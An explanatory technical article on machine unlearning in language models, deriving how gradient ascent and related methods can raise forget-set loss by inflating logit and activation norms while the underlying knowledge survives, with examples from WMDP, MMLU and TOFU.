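# Logit and activation norm inflation in language model unlearning

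## What unlearning optimises, and where size enters a language model

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as though some of its training data had been missing. For language models this usually means fine-tuning, a short further round of training, on two bodies of text: the forget set, which the model should no longer be able to produce or use, and the retain set, on which its behaviour should stay the same. Maini, Feng and colleagues (*TOFU*, 2024) give the example of a private person who appears in one Wikipedia article and wants a model to forget it. Li, Pan and colleagues (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) want providers to remove knowledge useful for biological or cyber attacks before releasing a model to the public. Lee, Kim and Jo (*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, 2026) describe the ideal result as a model indistinguishable from one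 that never trained on the forget set. Training that model from scratch costs too much, so people look for cheaper methods.

Most of the shortcuts lower the probability that the model gives to the forget text. Training can do this by changing what the model's internal vectors represent, or by changing the size of certain vectors and matrices while leaving most of what they represent intact. Logit and activation norm inflation is the second kind of change, where the sizes increase. A norm is the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) or the corresponding size of a matrix. Activations are the vectors that a model computes on the way to an answer, and logits are the raw scores that it computes near the end.

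### Why researchers read success from probability

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The forget-set likelihood is therefore easy to check, because it takes only one pass of the passage through the model and no answers have to be sampled or graded. Ordinary training raises this likelihood, so lowering it looks like running training backwards. Maini and colleagues raise the probability of the answer given the question to the power of one over the answer's length in tokens. The result is the exponential of minus the average loss per token, so a loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.90 and a loss of 4.7 to about 0.009.

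Three benchmarks come up again and again in this literature.

- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is Li and colleagues' set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, with 3,668 questions by the count in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) and 4,157 in one version of the original paper. Guessing scores 25%, so a score near 25% after unlearning counts as success.
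- MMLU comes from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, who collected 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Unlearning researchers run it beside WMDP as the check on general knowledge, which should survive.
- TOFU consists of 200 author biographies that GPT-4 invented, with 20 question-answer pairs each; a researcher first teaches them to a model and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since these people exist nowhere else, a model that learned only the remaining authors shows what successful forgetting looks like.

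All of these scores are computed from the model's output. On the two multiple-choice tests, the model's answer is whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability.

### One token through a transformer

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses the founding date of the World Health Organization as an example of a fact that nobody could guess exactly. Given the prompt "The World Health Organization was founded in", the model has to compute a probability for "1948" at the last token. For simplicity, we assume that "1948" is a single token.

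It begins by looking up a vector for that last token, the embedding. This is the first hidden state, $h^{(0)}$, a list of $d$ numbers ($d$ is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 model). The hidden state then passes through a stack of blocks. In each block an attention step computes a vector from this position and the earlier ones, which is how information about "World Health Organization" arrives at the final word. An MLP, a small feed-forward network, then computes another vector from this position alone. The block adds both to the hidden state:

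$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

Each block adds an update to the hidden state without overwriting it. After the last block, the hidden state is the first vector plus every update since (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). Researchers also call it the residual stream because it is a running total.

Attention steps and MLPs do not work on the raw total. A normalisation layer first rescales a copy of the hidden state to a standard size, and one more such layer follows the last block. According to *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), the Llama and Qwen models use the type known as RMSNorm and the Pythia models use LayerNorm. With $h$ for the hidden state after the last block, RMSNorm is

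$$\hat h = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(h) = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt d}$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned list of weights, one for each coordinate, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. LayerNorm differs in subtracting the mean of the entries first and, in GPT-2, adding a learned offset at the end.

The unembedding matrix turns the result into scores. It has one row $w_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2), and the logit of a token is the inner product $z_v = w_v \cdot \hat h$. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

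$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose only three tokens have logits high enough to matter, with "1948" at 6 and "1947" and "1949" at 3 each. Softmax gives "1948" a probability of 0.91. If unlearning lowers its logit to −1 and leaves the other two unchanged, its probability falls to 0.009. The logit gap, which is the highest logit minus the logit of the forget token, rises from 0 to 4.

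Size can enter this computation at several points, and the steps that follow treat it differently.

| Where | What can grow | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights of attention and the MLP | The vectors that a block adds | They join the hidden state at full length |
| Hidden state | Its norm | The next normalisation layer divides out the total length |
| Learned weights $\gamma$ of the final normalisation | Their entries | The growth passes straight into the logits |
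| Unembedding matrix | The length of its rows | The growth passes straight into the logits |
| Logits | The differences between them | Softmax turns larger differences into more lopsided probabilities |

A ceiling on the logits follows from these definitions; it is elementary algebra for an RMSNorm model, not a published result. The vector $h/\mathrm{rms}(h)$ always has length $\sqrt d$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

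$$|z_v| \le \sqrt d \,\lVert \gamma \odot w_v \rVert$$

A logit cannot exceed this limit, however large the norm of the hidden state, unless $\gamma$ or the norm of the token's row in the unembedding matrix also grows. Logits can still change substantially below the limit, because the hidden state can turn towards or away from a token's row.

The hidden state's length can still do harm. If a block adds one very long vector, the normalisation layer shrinks everything else in the total. Ordinary models already do this on a small scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that add norm to the hidden state along directions that the unembedding matrix almost cancels out. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), this flattens the token probabilities without changing their ranking.

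### The loss and the objectives that raise it

For a token $y$ the loss is the negative logarithm of its probability, which in terms of logits is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = \log \sum_v e^{\,z_v - z_y}$$

In the example above, the loss on "1948" is about 0.1 before unlearning and 4.7 after. The loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. Multiplying every logit by a constant does change the loss, because it scales those differences.

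Maini and colleagues average this loss over the tokens of an answer and then over all examples. Write $L_F(w)$ for the average on the forget set and $L_R(w)$ for the average on the retain set, where $w$ now stands for all of the model's weights. Gradient ascent (GA) makes the forget loss as large as it can, which is the same as minimising

$$J_{\mathrm{GA}}(w) = -L_F(w)$$

Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set:

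$$J_{\mathrm{GradDiff}}(w) = -L_F(w) + \alpha L_R(w)$$

Maini and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$ and draw one random retain example for each forget example, which keeps the computation proportional to the size of the forget set. Deeb and Roger tune $\alpha$ to balance low accuracy on the forget questions against high accuracy on the others, and they note that $\alpha = 0$ reduces the method to gradient ascent.

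Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, write the common unlearning objective as a weighted sum of a forget term and a retain term. Much of the difference between methods is in the forget term. In negative preference optimisation (NPO), its effect weakens as the model's probability for the forget text drops below a reference model's. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model's hidden states on forget text towards a random vector with a large norm.

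The term $-L_F$ depends on the weights only through the final probabilities. It does not refer to hidden states or to any fact, so all weight changes that raise $L_F$ by the same amount are equivalent under it, whether they erase the date or only enlarge something that masks it. The retain term penalises some of these changes, but only through their effect on retain text, so neither term penalises one that affects only forget text.

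### Suppression and removal

The earlier fall in the model's probability for "1948", from 0.91 to 0.009, could reflect either suppression or removal. In suppression, the middle layers still compute a hidden state that separates 1948 from 1949, but a change in the later layers stops that distinction from reaching the output. Undoing that change brings the date back. In removal, nothing in the weights favours 1948 over 1949 any more, so repairing the later layers cannot bring the date back.

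Deeb and Roger define removal precisely with a thought experiment. In another world, the organisation dates from 1949, and a model trained there undergoes the same unlearning procedure. If the procedure removes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two worlds. In symbols, $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$, meaning that the weights after unlearning, $U(\theta)$, share no information with the answer, $Y$.

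The loss of 4.7 fits suppression easily. It also fits removal in which training wiped the date and damaged much else, but it does not fit ignorance very well. A model that had never seen the date might still place the organisation in the middle of the twentieth century. If it spread its probability evenly over twenty years, "1948" would get 5%, a loss of about 3.0. A very high forget loss is therefore more a reason for suspicion than for confidence. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports this overshoot in trained models. With the amount of forgetting matched on TOFU, models after gradient ascent or NPO had a KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) of 0.7 to 1.2 from a model retrained without the forget set. Methods that try to restore the original distribution came within about 0.1.

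Averaging over tokens also hides which tokens the model has forgotten. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives the example of a question asking for the full name of an invented author born in Kuwait City. After standard unlearning, the model had largely stopped producing the usual opening of the answer. But when the experimenters supplied that opening, up to the word before the name, the model completed it with the right name, with a leakage score of about 0.9 at every stage of unlearning. Much of what the model had forgotten was the stock opening, which does not reveal the name.

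The strongest evidence that suppression is common comes from Deeb and Roger's retraining test. They unlearned a set of mutually independent facts in Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, then fine-tuned it on four-fifths of those facts (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. Because learning some of the facts cannot teach the others, any above-chance accuracy on the remaining questions must come from information still in the weights. For facts from the original pretraining, and for unlearning that lowered retain accuracy by at most 5%, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the accuracy before unlearning. The methods tested included gradient difference and RMU. The test shows that the information was still in the model, but it cannot identify what was hiding it.

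Lee and colleagues tested how well various measures distinguish thirty models that had trained on the forget text from thirty that had not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probability of the forget answer scored 0.816. Their own measure, which copies hidden states from the tested model into the original model to see whether the original can still decode the fact, scored 0.971. TOFU's truth ratio, which uses only outputs and compares the probability of a correct answer with that of several wrong ones, scored 0.947, but it became unstable after the models trained for one more epoch on the forget set.

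A similar result for image classifiers is harder to interpret. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods, many of which had reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%. Putting the original model's features for that class back into a middle layer often restored accuracy to nearly 100%. The same intervention also produced 95.7% to 99.6% accuracy on one dataset in a model that had started from a general pretrained checkpoint and then trained only on the retain set. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features left over from pretraining. However, the intervention amplified the difference between the two models' features tenfold, so it may have supplied some of the answer itself.

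None of this establishes whether size is responsible. A model can suppress a fact without unusual growth anywhere, by learning to reply "I don't know", and growth can accompany real damage to what the weights store. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of a small artificial network, recommends measuring the magnitude of an output separately from what an observer can still distinguish with it, because a useful signal could survive in that network at very small magnitude. For language models, the corresponding question is how much of a rise in the forget loss comes from a change of size.

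## How changing size alone lowers a token's probability

Many chatbots have a temperature setting, which divides every logit by the same number before softmax. The lower the temperature, the more lopsided the next-token probabilities. Training can have the same effect if it enlarges or shrinks the weights that produce the logits. Whether this lowers a forget token's probability depends on the token's rank.

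### One factor on every logit

Multiply every logit by a positive factor $a$, which is the same as setting the temperature to $1/a$. The log-probability of token $y$ becomes

$$\log p_y(a) = a z_y - \log \sum_v e^{a z_v}$$

Differentiating the first term with respect to $a$ gives $z_y$. Differentiating the second gives the average of all the logits, weighted by the probabilities that the model assigns at that scale. So

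$$\frac{d \log p_y}{da} = z_y - \bar z(a), \qquad \bar z(a) = \sum_v p_v(a)\, z_v$$

This formula is standard. Mattei and Loureiro prove the key step as a lemma in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), and *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) derives the same relation in terms of temperature to infer whether a text was in a model's training data. The consequences for unlearning below are derived from the formula and are not published results.

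Scaling up lowers a token's probability only if its logit is below the weighted average. Mattei and Loureiro also show that this average rises with $a$, at a rate equal to the variance of the logits. As $a$ grows, the average approaches the top logit, so every lower-ranked token eventually falls below it and then loses probability. The top-ranked token's logit is never below the average, so scaling up raises its probability and only scaling down can lower it.

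Take three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0, and let the forget token have either the highest or the second-highest.

| Forget token's logit | Rival's logit | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 2$ | $a = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

In the first row, the weighted average logit at $a = 1$ is 2.63, which is above the forget token's logit of 2, so scaling up lowers that token's probability. In the second row, the same scale factors make the memorised token almost certain.

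Scaling down cannot reduce the most likely token's probability below $1/V$, where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, because the probabilities add up to one and no other token is more likely. This minimum is 0.33 in the example. For Llama 3, with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, it is about 0.000008, which corresponds to a loss of 11.8. A model could therefore reach a very high forget loss by scaling down alone, but only by giving almost equal probability to every token. Even then, a user who always took the most likely token would get the memorised text.

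A three-token example understates how quickly scaling down the logits lowers the top token's probability, because a real vocabulary has a long tail of lower-ranked tokens. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) found that the sorted logits of Llama-3.2-1B fall roughly linearly with the logarithm of their rank. For the top 2,000 tokens, the fit is $z_{(r)} \approx \mu - \alpha \log r$, where $r$ is the rank and $\mu$ and $\alpha$ depend on the context. Softmax then makes the probability of the token at rank $r$ proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$, and multiplying all logits by $a$ changes this to $r^{-a\alpha}$. The next table uses $\alpha = 2$, an illustrative value, not a measured one, and ignores every token after the 2,000th.

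| Rank of the forget token | $a = 0.25$ | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 2$ | $a = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.996 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.061 | 0.15 | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.00009 | 0.00000001 |

Halving the logits lowers the top token's probability from 0.61 to 0.12, a much larger drop than in the three-token example. As the logits shrink, the probability of the token at rank 10 rises and then falls. The straight line is least reliable for the top-ranked tokens, and *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* keeps some logits exact and uses the line only for the rest when it reconstructs the model's probabilities. The table therefore shows the general pattern and does not predict the probabilities of any particular model.

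### A small change of ranking, then a large factor

The logit gap is what decides how far scaling up can raise the loss. Write $g$ for the gap at $a = 1$. The loss is the logarithm of a sum of $V$ terms, the largest of which is $e^{ag}$, so

$$a g \;\le\; \ell(a) \;\le\; a g + \log V$$

If the forget token ranks first, $g$ is zero and the loss cannot exceed $\log V$, so the token's probability cannot fall below $1/V$. If any other token has even a slightly higher logit, the loss grows without limit as $a$ grows.

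An easy way to raise the forget loss is therefore to let a rival token slightly overtake the forget token and then scale up all the logits. Suppose the forget token's logit is 3, a rival's is 2 and a third token's is 0, which gives the forget token a probability of 0.71. Lowering only the forget token's logit would bring this probability down to 0.018 at a logit of about −1.9. But if training lowers the forget token's logit to 2.4 and raises the rival's to 2.6, multiplying all the logits by 20 also brings the probability to 0.018. The rival now ranks first, but before scaling the forget token's logit is only 0.2 lower, so the evidence for the memorised token relative to its rival is nearly as strong as it was.

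When the loss is averaged over a whole answer, scaling up the logits can make the model appear to have forgotten the answer because of a single token. Suppose the model ranks nine tokens of a ten-token answer first by a wide margin, but a rival leads the tenth by a logit gap of 1. Multiplying the logits by $a = 40$ gives the tenth token a loss of 40 and leaves the other nine with losses near zero, so the average loss is 4. By that measure the model has forgotten the answer, although it still ranks nine of the ten tokens first.

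Setting the temperature to $a$ undoes the scaling, because it divides the logits by $a$ and returns exactly the probabilities from before. Mattei and Loureiro show that the same result can be computed from the probabilities alone, by raising each one to the power $1/a$ and dividing by the new total. In the example, a temperature of 20 raises the forget token's probability from 0.018 to 0.43, but not to the original 0.71, because the ranking has also changed. If the model had only scaled the logits, the right temperature would restore the original probability completely.

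An evaluator who does not know $a$ can estimate it by finding the temperature that gives the lowest loss on ordinary text. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is convex in $a$ and has a single minimum if the model's top choice is wrong at least once. This estimate works only if the factor is the same on ordinary text and forget text.

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive factor never changes their ranking, so it leaves accuracy on multiple-choice tests such as WMDP and MMLU unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear transformation of the logits that preserves every top choice. A fall in WMDP accuracy therefore requires some other change to the logits, even if uniform scaling causes most of the rise in the forget loss.

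The retain set only weakly limits a uniform factor $a$ when $a$ is close to 1. Mattei and Loureiro cite evidence that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, meaning that their probabilities roughly match how often each token comes next. For a perfectly calibrated model, $a = 1$ gives the lowest loss on ordinary text. The loss is almost flat near this minimum, so a small change in $a$ raises it in proportion to $(a-1)^2$, while the gain on the forget set is proportional to $a - 1$. The next table shows this for logits of 3, 2 and 0 on both kinds of text, with the forget token at 2.

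| Factor $a$ | Rise in forget loss | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 0.76 |

Scaling by a factor of 4 raises the retain loss noticeably, so a retain term with a substantial weight would discourage it. Scaling that affects only forget text would not raise the retain loss.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that training can raise the loss on a token either by lowering its logit or by raising another logit that already dominates the softmax. They write that unlearning methods sometimes raise the dominant logit, and they give this as their reason for trying a different objective, but they do not measure how often it happens.

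*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from the first token that unlearned models predict in answer to WMDP's biosecurity questions. After gradient ascent or NPO, the entropy of the prediction (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) was extremely low, and a few tokens had very large logits. The original model and the RMU model had smaller logits. Some of the highest-scoring tokens were rare or unrelated to the question.

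Unlearning also changed the ranking of these models' logits. Irrelevant tokens rose to the top, and MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 43.7% after NPO, neither of which could result from multiplying all the logits by a constant. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the gradient-ascent models chose it very often, but they chose an unrelated sentence about as often when it was used instead. With the position of the extra option shuffled, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the unrelated sentence 18%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The results fit a change in ranking together with a large increase in scale, but they don't show how much each contributed.

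### Rescaling the hidden state

The hidden state passes through a normalisation layer before anything reads it, so changes in its size have a different effect. The following is again a derivation, for a model with RMSNorm. Multiply the hidden state $h$ by a positive factor $s$. Its root mean square also grows by a factor of $s$, and the two cancel:

$$\frac{s h}{\mathrm{rms}(s h)} = \frac{h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}$$

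Rescaling the hidden state $h$ by $s$ leaves the normalised input to the next attention step or MLP unchanged, so it computes the same update $u$. But the block now adds $u$ to $sh$ instead of $h$. The next normalisation layer gives the same output for $sh + u$ as for $h + u/s$, so the rescaling is equivalent to dividing the next update by $s$.

Suppose a late block adds an update of length 5 that supports "1948", at right angles to a hidden state of length 10. After normalisation, the update makes up 0.45 of the total length. If the earlier hidden state is five times longer, this share falls to 0.10. The block still retrieves the date and writes it at the same strength, but the logits now depend mostly on the earlier layers' output. If those layers favour a different year, "1948" can stop being the top-ranked token. Unlike rescaling the logits, rescaling the earlier hidden state can therefore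 change the ranking.

The equivalence is exact only for a single update. The next block receives a different mixture and may compute a different update, so the effect on a deep model depends on how its later layers respond.

### Adding one long vector

Instead of lengthening the whole hidden state, training can add one long vector to it. Let $h$ have length $H$, and add a vector $v$ of length $c$ at right angles to it. By Pythagoras the total has length $\sqrt{H^2 + c^2}$, and normalisation divides by this instead of by $H$. The original signal therefore shrinks by a factor of

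$$f = \frac{H}{\sqrt{H^2 + c^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c/H)^2}}$$

At $c = H$ the factor is 0.71, at $c = 3H$ it is 0.32, and at $c = 10H$ it is 0.10. When $c$ is much larger than $H$, the signal is roughly $H/c$ of what it was.

Assuming a right angle is reasonable for a random vector, because in 4,096 dimensions the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a given one is typically about 1/64. With $c = 3H$, a cosine of that size changes the factor only from 0.316 to 0.315. The length of the random target vector therefore matters a lot in RMU.

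If the long vector is added just before the final normalisation, its effect on the logits depends on whether the unembedding matrix maps it to zero. If it does, the vector adds nothing directly to any logit, and the normalisation multiplies every logit by $f$, which is scaling down with $a = f$. For example, a forget token with a logit of 3, competing with tokens at 2 and 0, falls from a probability of 0.71 to 0.47 at $c = 3H$ and to 0.38 at $c = 10H$, but remains the most likely token.

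Now suppose that the vector does change the logits through the unembedding matrix, adding 5 to the logit of the third token. Without any shrinking, the three logits would be 3, 2 and 5, and the forget token's probability would be 0.11. With the shrinking that comes from $c = 3H$, the logits are about 0.95, 0.63 and 5, and the probability is 0.017. The vector lowers the forget token's probability both by raising the third token's logit and by shrinking the other two.

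Ordinary models already contain neurons that add norm in directions the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium that had the 15th largest output weight norm in the layer, but whose effects varied less across the logits than those of any other neuron. Raising its activation greatly increased the scale that LayerNorm divides by and raised the entropy, while leaving the order of the tokens largely unchanged. Another neuron reduced both the scale and the entropy.

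*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* tested whether normalisation was responsible by setting a neuron to its average activation and measuring the change in the loss, first normally and then with LayerNorm's scale held fixed. The two results hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six of these entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. For some of the six, the effect with the scale fixed was only a small fraction of the total effect. These neurons write in a small set of directions that the unembedding matrix barely reads. The matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it reads each direction, drop close to zero only at about the 755th of 768.

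On repeated text, where GPT-2 Small becomes very confident, limiting one of these neurons to its earlier average activation reduced the entropy by up to 70%. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents a very large loss when the model is confidently wrong. Pretraining therefore produced a way to adjust the size of the logits separately for each token of text, which a model would need in order to scale them only on a forget set. This experiment did not test whether unlearning uses these neurons.

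When a vector is added in a middle layer, every later attention step and MLP also reads the original signal at a fraction $f$ of its usual strength. Because MLPs are nonlinear, their outputs do not simply shrink in proportion, and a neuron that needs a strong signal may not activate at all. The final normalisation also scales down the later layers' updates more than usual, because they are added to a longer vector. The output distribution can therefore be quite different from a flattened version of the original.

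Still, adding $v$ does not erase $h$. Anyone who knows the direction of $v$ can remove the component along it at the layer where $v$ was added. This recovers $h$ exactly if $h$ and $v$ are orthogonal. Otherwise, it also removes the small part of $h$ that lies along $v$.

### Scaling up one layer's output

A single attention step or MLP can produce the long vector. Suppose an MLP normally writes an output of length $H/5$ at right angles to the rest of the hidden state, which has length $H$. Multiplying the MLP's output weights by 15 makes its output $3H$ long. After normalisation, the rest of the hidden state shrinks to 0.32 of its former strength, while the MLP's output grows from 0.20 to 0.95 of the normalised length. A multiplier of 50 would shrink the rest to 0.10 of its former strength.

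The model's prediction then depends on this MLP's output. For the question about the World Health Organization, scaling up the output makes "1948" more likely if the output favours that date, and less likely if it favours some other token or nothing in particular. The MLP's output also varies from text to text, unlike an added vector of fixed direction.

This variation allows the scaling to be selective. An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' activations, each multiplied by that neuron's column of output weights. Enlarging the columns of neurons that are active mainly on forget text barely changes the hidden states on retain text, so the retain loss rises little. Multiplying the whole matrix affects both kinds of text, in proportion to how much the MLP writes on each. If another component has learned to write in the opposite direction to this MLP, the larger output can break a cancellation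 that the model relied on. The formula for right angles does not apply in that case, and the hidden state may become shorter.

### What the final normalisation allows

As derived earlier, the final normalisation puts an upper bound on every logit. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes this bound geometrically. The normalised hidden states lie on a sphere, which the learned weights $\gamma$ and the unembedding matrix stretch and rotate into a high-dimensional ellipse. Every logit vector the model can produce lies on this ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues state that this applies to virtually all widely used language models, because they all have a final normalisation layer.

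The limit on a single logit carries over to the loss, by a derivation from the same definitions. For a forget token $y$ and any rival $u$ in an RMSNorm model,

$$z_u - z_y \;\le\; \sqrt d \,\lVert \gamma \odot (w_u - w_y) \rVert$$

If training leaves $\gamma$ and the unembedding matrix frozen, the right-hand side is a constant for each rival token. The logit gap cannot exceed the largest of these constants, and the loss cannot exceed that maximum plus $\log V$. In a LayerNorm model, the learned offset adds another constant. Normalisation layers also add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. According to Finlayson and colleagues, this places the outputs slightly inside the ellipse, so the limit still holds.

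The limit is far above the gap that unlearning needs. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so $\sqrt d$ is 64. If the weighted difference between two tokens' rows had a length of 1, the gap between their logits could be as large as 64. A gap of 4, which makes a memorised token very unlikely, would require a cosine of only 1/16 between the normalised hidden state and that difference. Freezing the output weights prevents the forget loss from growing indefinitely, but a change in the hidden state's direction can still raise it to a level that looks like successful forgetting.

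Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, rescaled the logits to a constant length during training to keep image classifiers from becoming overconfident. They did this because ordinary training kept lengthening the logits even on examples that the classifier already got right. They proved that with a constant length, the loss cannot fall below a certain value, which is about 0.80 for ten classes and a length of 1. Limiting the size of the logits in unlearning also bounds the loss, but it restricts how high the loss can go.

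With frozen output weights, a model can still scale all its logits up together, but only by a limited amount. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that the directions the unembedding matrix nearly ignores hold a substantial part of the hidden state's norm. In its experiments, removing such directions changed the entropy of the output, apparently because RMSNorm then divided by a different length. If the ignored part has length $c$ and the rest has length $H$, removing the ignored part multiplies every logit by $\sqrt{1 + (c/H)^2}$, which is 3.2 for $c = 3H$. After that, the logits can change only if the remaining part of the hidden state changes direction.

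Larger output weights remove the limit. In an RMSNorm model without an output offset, multiplying either the $d$ numbers in $\gamma$ or the whole unembedding matrix by $a$ multiplies every logit by exactly $a$. In a LayerNorm model, multiplying $\gamma$ doesn't scale the contribution of the learned offset, so the ranking of tokens can shift slightly. Scaling $\gamma$ or the unembedding matrix also changes the ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues found that even the second-to-last training checkpoint of Olmo 2 produced outputs clearly distinguishable from those of the final model. If an unlearned model's output weights are frozen, its outputs must stay on the original ellipse, however large the norms of its hidden states become.

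## Why gradient ascent makes logits and weights grow

Scaling up the logits lowers the forget token's probability only once another token has a higher logit. Gradient ascent tends to push the forget token's logit below another token's and scale up the logits at the same time, although its objective does not refer to logit size. This happens because the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits shrinks as ordinary training succeeds but stays large as ascent succeeds.

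### A push that does not fade

Differentiating the loss on a token $y$ with respect to the logits gives

$$\nabla_z \ell = p - e_y$$

where $p$ lists the probabilities of all the tokens, and the one-hot vector $e_y$ has a 1 in the position of $y$ and 0 everywhere else. Take the earlier example, with "1948" at a probability of 0.91 and its two rivals at 0.045 each. The gradient is (−0.09, 0.045, 0.045), which has a length of 0.11. Once unlearning has brought "1948" down to 0.009, the gradient is (−0.99, 0.50, 0.50), with a length of 1.21.

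The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target. Ordinary training subtracts a multiple of this vector from the logits, so the correction shrinks as the model assigns the target token more probability. Gradient ascent adds the vector instead. As the forget token's probability approaches zero, the vector's length stays between 1 and $\sqrt 2$, so each step changes the logits by almost as much as the one before. Each step lowers the forget token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability, so the most likely alternative gets the largest increase.

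A two-token calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how much this matters. It lets the logits move freely at a rate equal to the gradient and measures time as learning rate multiplied by number of steps. Starting from equal logits, 1,000 units of ordinary training put the forget token 7.6 ahead of its rival. Ascent then needs another 1,000 units to make the logits equal again, because the gradient is just as small on the way back. Over the next 1,000 units of ascent, the rival moves about 2,000 ahead. The lead grows logarithmically with time under ordinary training and linearly under ascent.

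In the example, ascent retraces the training and then goes far past the starting point. A real model is even less likely to return to its earlier state, because it learned the forget text alongside everything else. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) accordingly rejects the idea that ascent on the forget set reverses the original training.

### How large a gap a given loss requires

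Without any rescaling, the bound from the previous section ties the loss on a token to its logit gap $g$:

$$g \;\le\; \ell \;\le\; g + \log V$$

Both inequalities also hold for the average loss and average gap over a whole forget set. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so $\log V$ is 10.4.

| Forget loss | Smallest possible logit gap | Largest possible logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 0 | about 4.7 |
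| 10.4 | 0 | about 10.4 |
| 20 | 9.6 | 20 |
| 50 | 39.6 | 50 |
| 100 | 89.6 | 100 |

A loss of up to 10.4 ($\log V$) requires no logit gap, because the model can reach it by spreading probability evenly, with the forget token tied for first place. A loss of 50 requires the leading token's logit to exceed the forget token's by at least 39.6 on average. A forget loss far above $\log V$ therefore implies inflated logit differences, even if nobody has measured the logits. It also means that the model predicts the forget text far worse than a uniform guess would.

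### The divergence theorems

In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) trace this growth from the logits back to the weights. Their proofs are for a plain MLP, in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer computes the logits as $z = W_L a$, where $W_L$ is its weight matrix and $a$ is the previous layer's output.

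Their Lemma 3.1 states that if the loss grows without limit during ascent, so does the length of the logit vector. The proof uses a version of the inequality above. The loss can exceed the gap by at most about $\log V$, so if the loss grows without limit, the gap must too. Then either the rival's logit rises without limit or the forget token's logit falls without limit.

Theorem 3.1 starts from $\lVert z \rVert \le \lVert W_L \rVert \lVert a \rVert$, where the norm of $W_L$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Suppose that the length of $a$ never exceeds some constant, say 10. If the logit vector reaches a length of 2,000, the norm of $W_L$ must be at least 200, and as the logits diverge the norm diverges too. Now suppose instead that $a$ grows without limit. The last weights need not grow in that case, but their gradient must, because

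$$\lVert \nabla_{W_L} \ell \rVert = \lVert p - e_y \rVert \, \lVert a \rVert$$

and the factor $\lVert p - e_y \rVert$ stays away from zero under ascent. Either the last weights or their gradients therefore become arbitrarily large.

The theorem assumes that the loss diverges. It does not show that gradient ascent on a particular network makes the loss arbitrarily high, or how many steps that would take.

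Garg and colleagues also prove a result about earlier layers, where the gradient is a product that includes $W_L$. They assume that $a$ stays bounded, that the gradient at the logits keeps a component along the direction that $W_L$ stretches most, and that the layers in between never shrink a gradient to zero. Under these assumptions, the gradients in earlier layers grow as $W_L$ grows. The last assumption looks too weak for the proof. It requires the smallest stretch factor of those layers to be positive at each step, but the proof works only if the factor stays above a fixed positive number. If the factor shrank towards zero as fast as $W_L$ grew, the earlier gradients could stay bounded.

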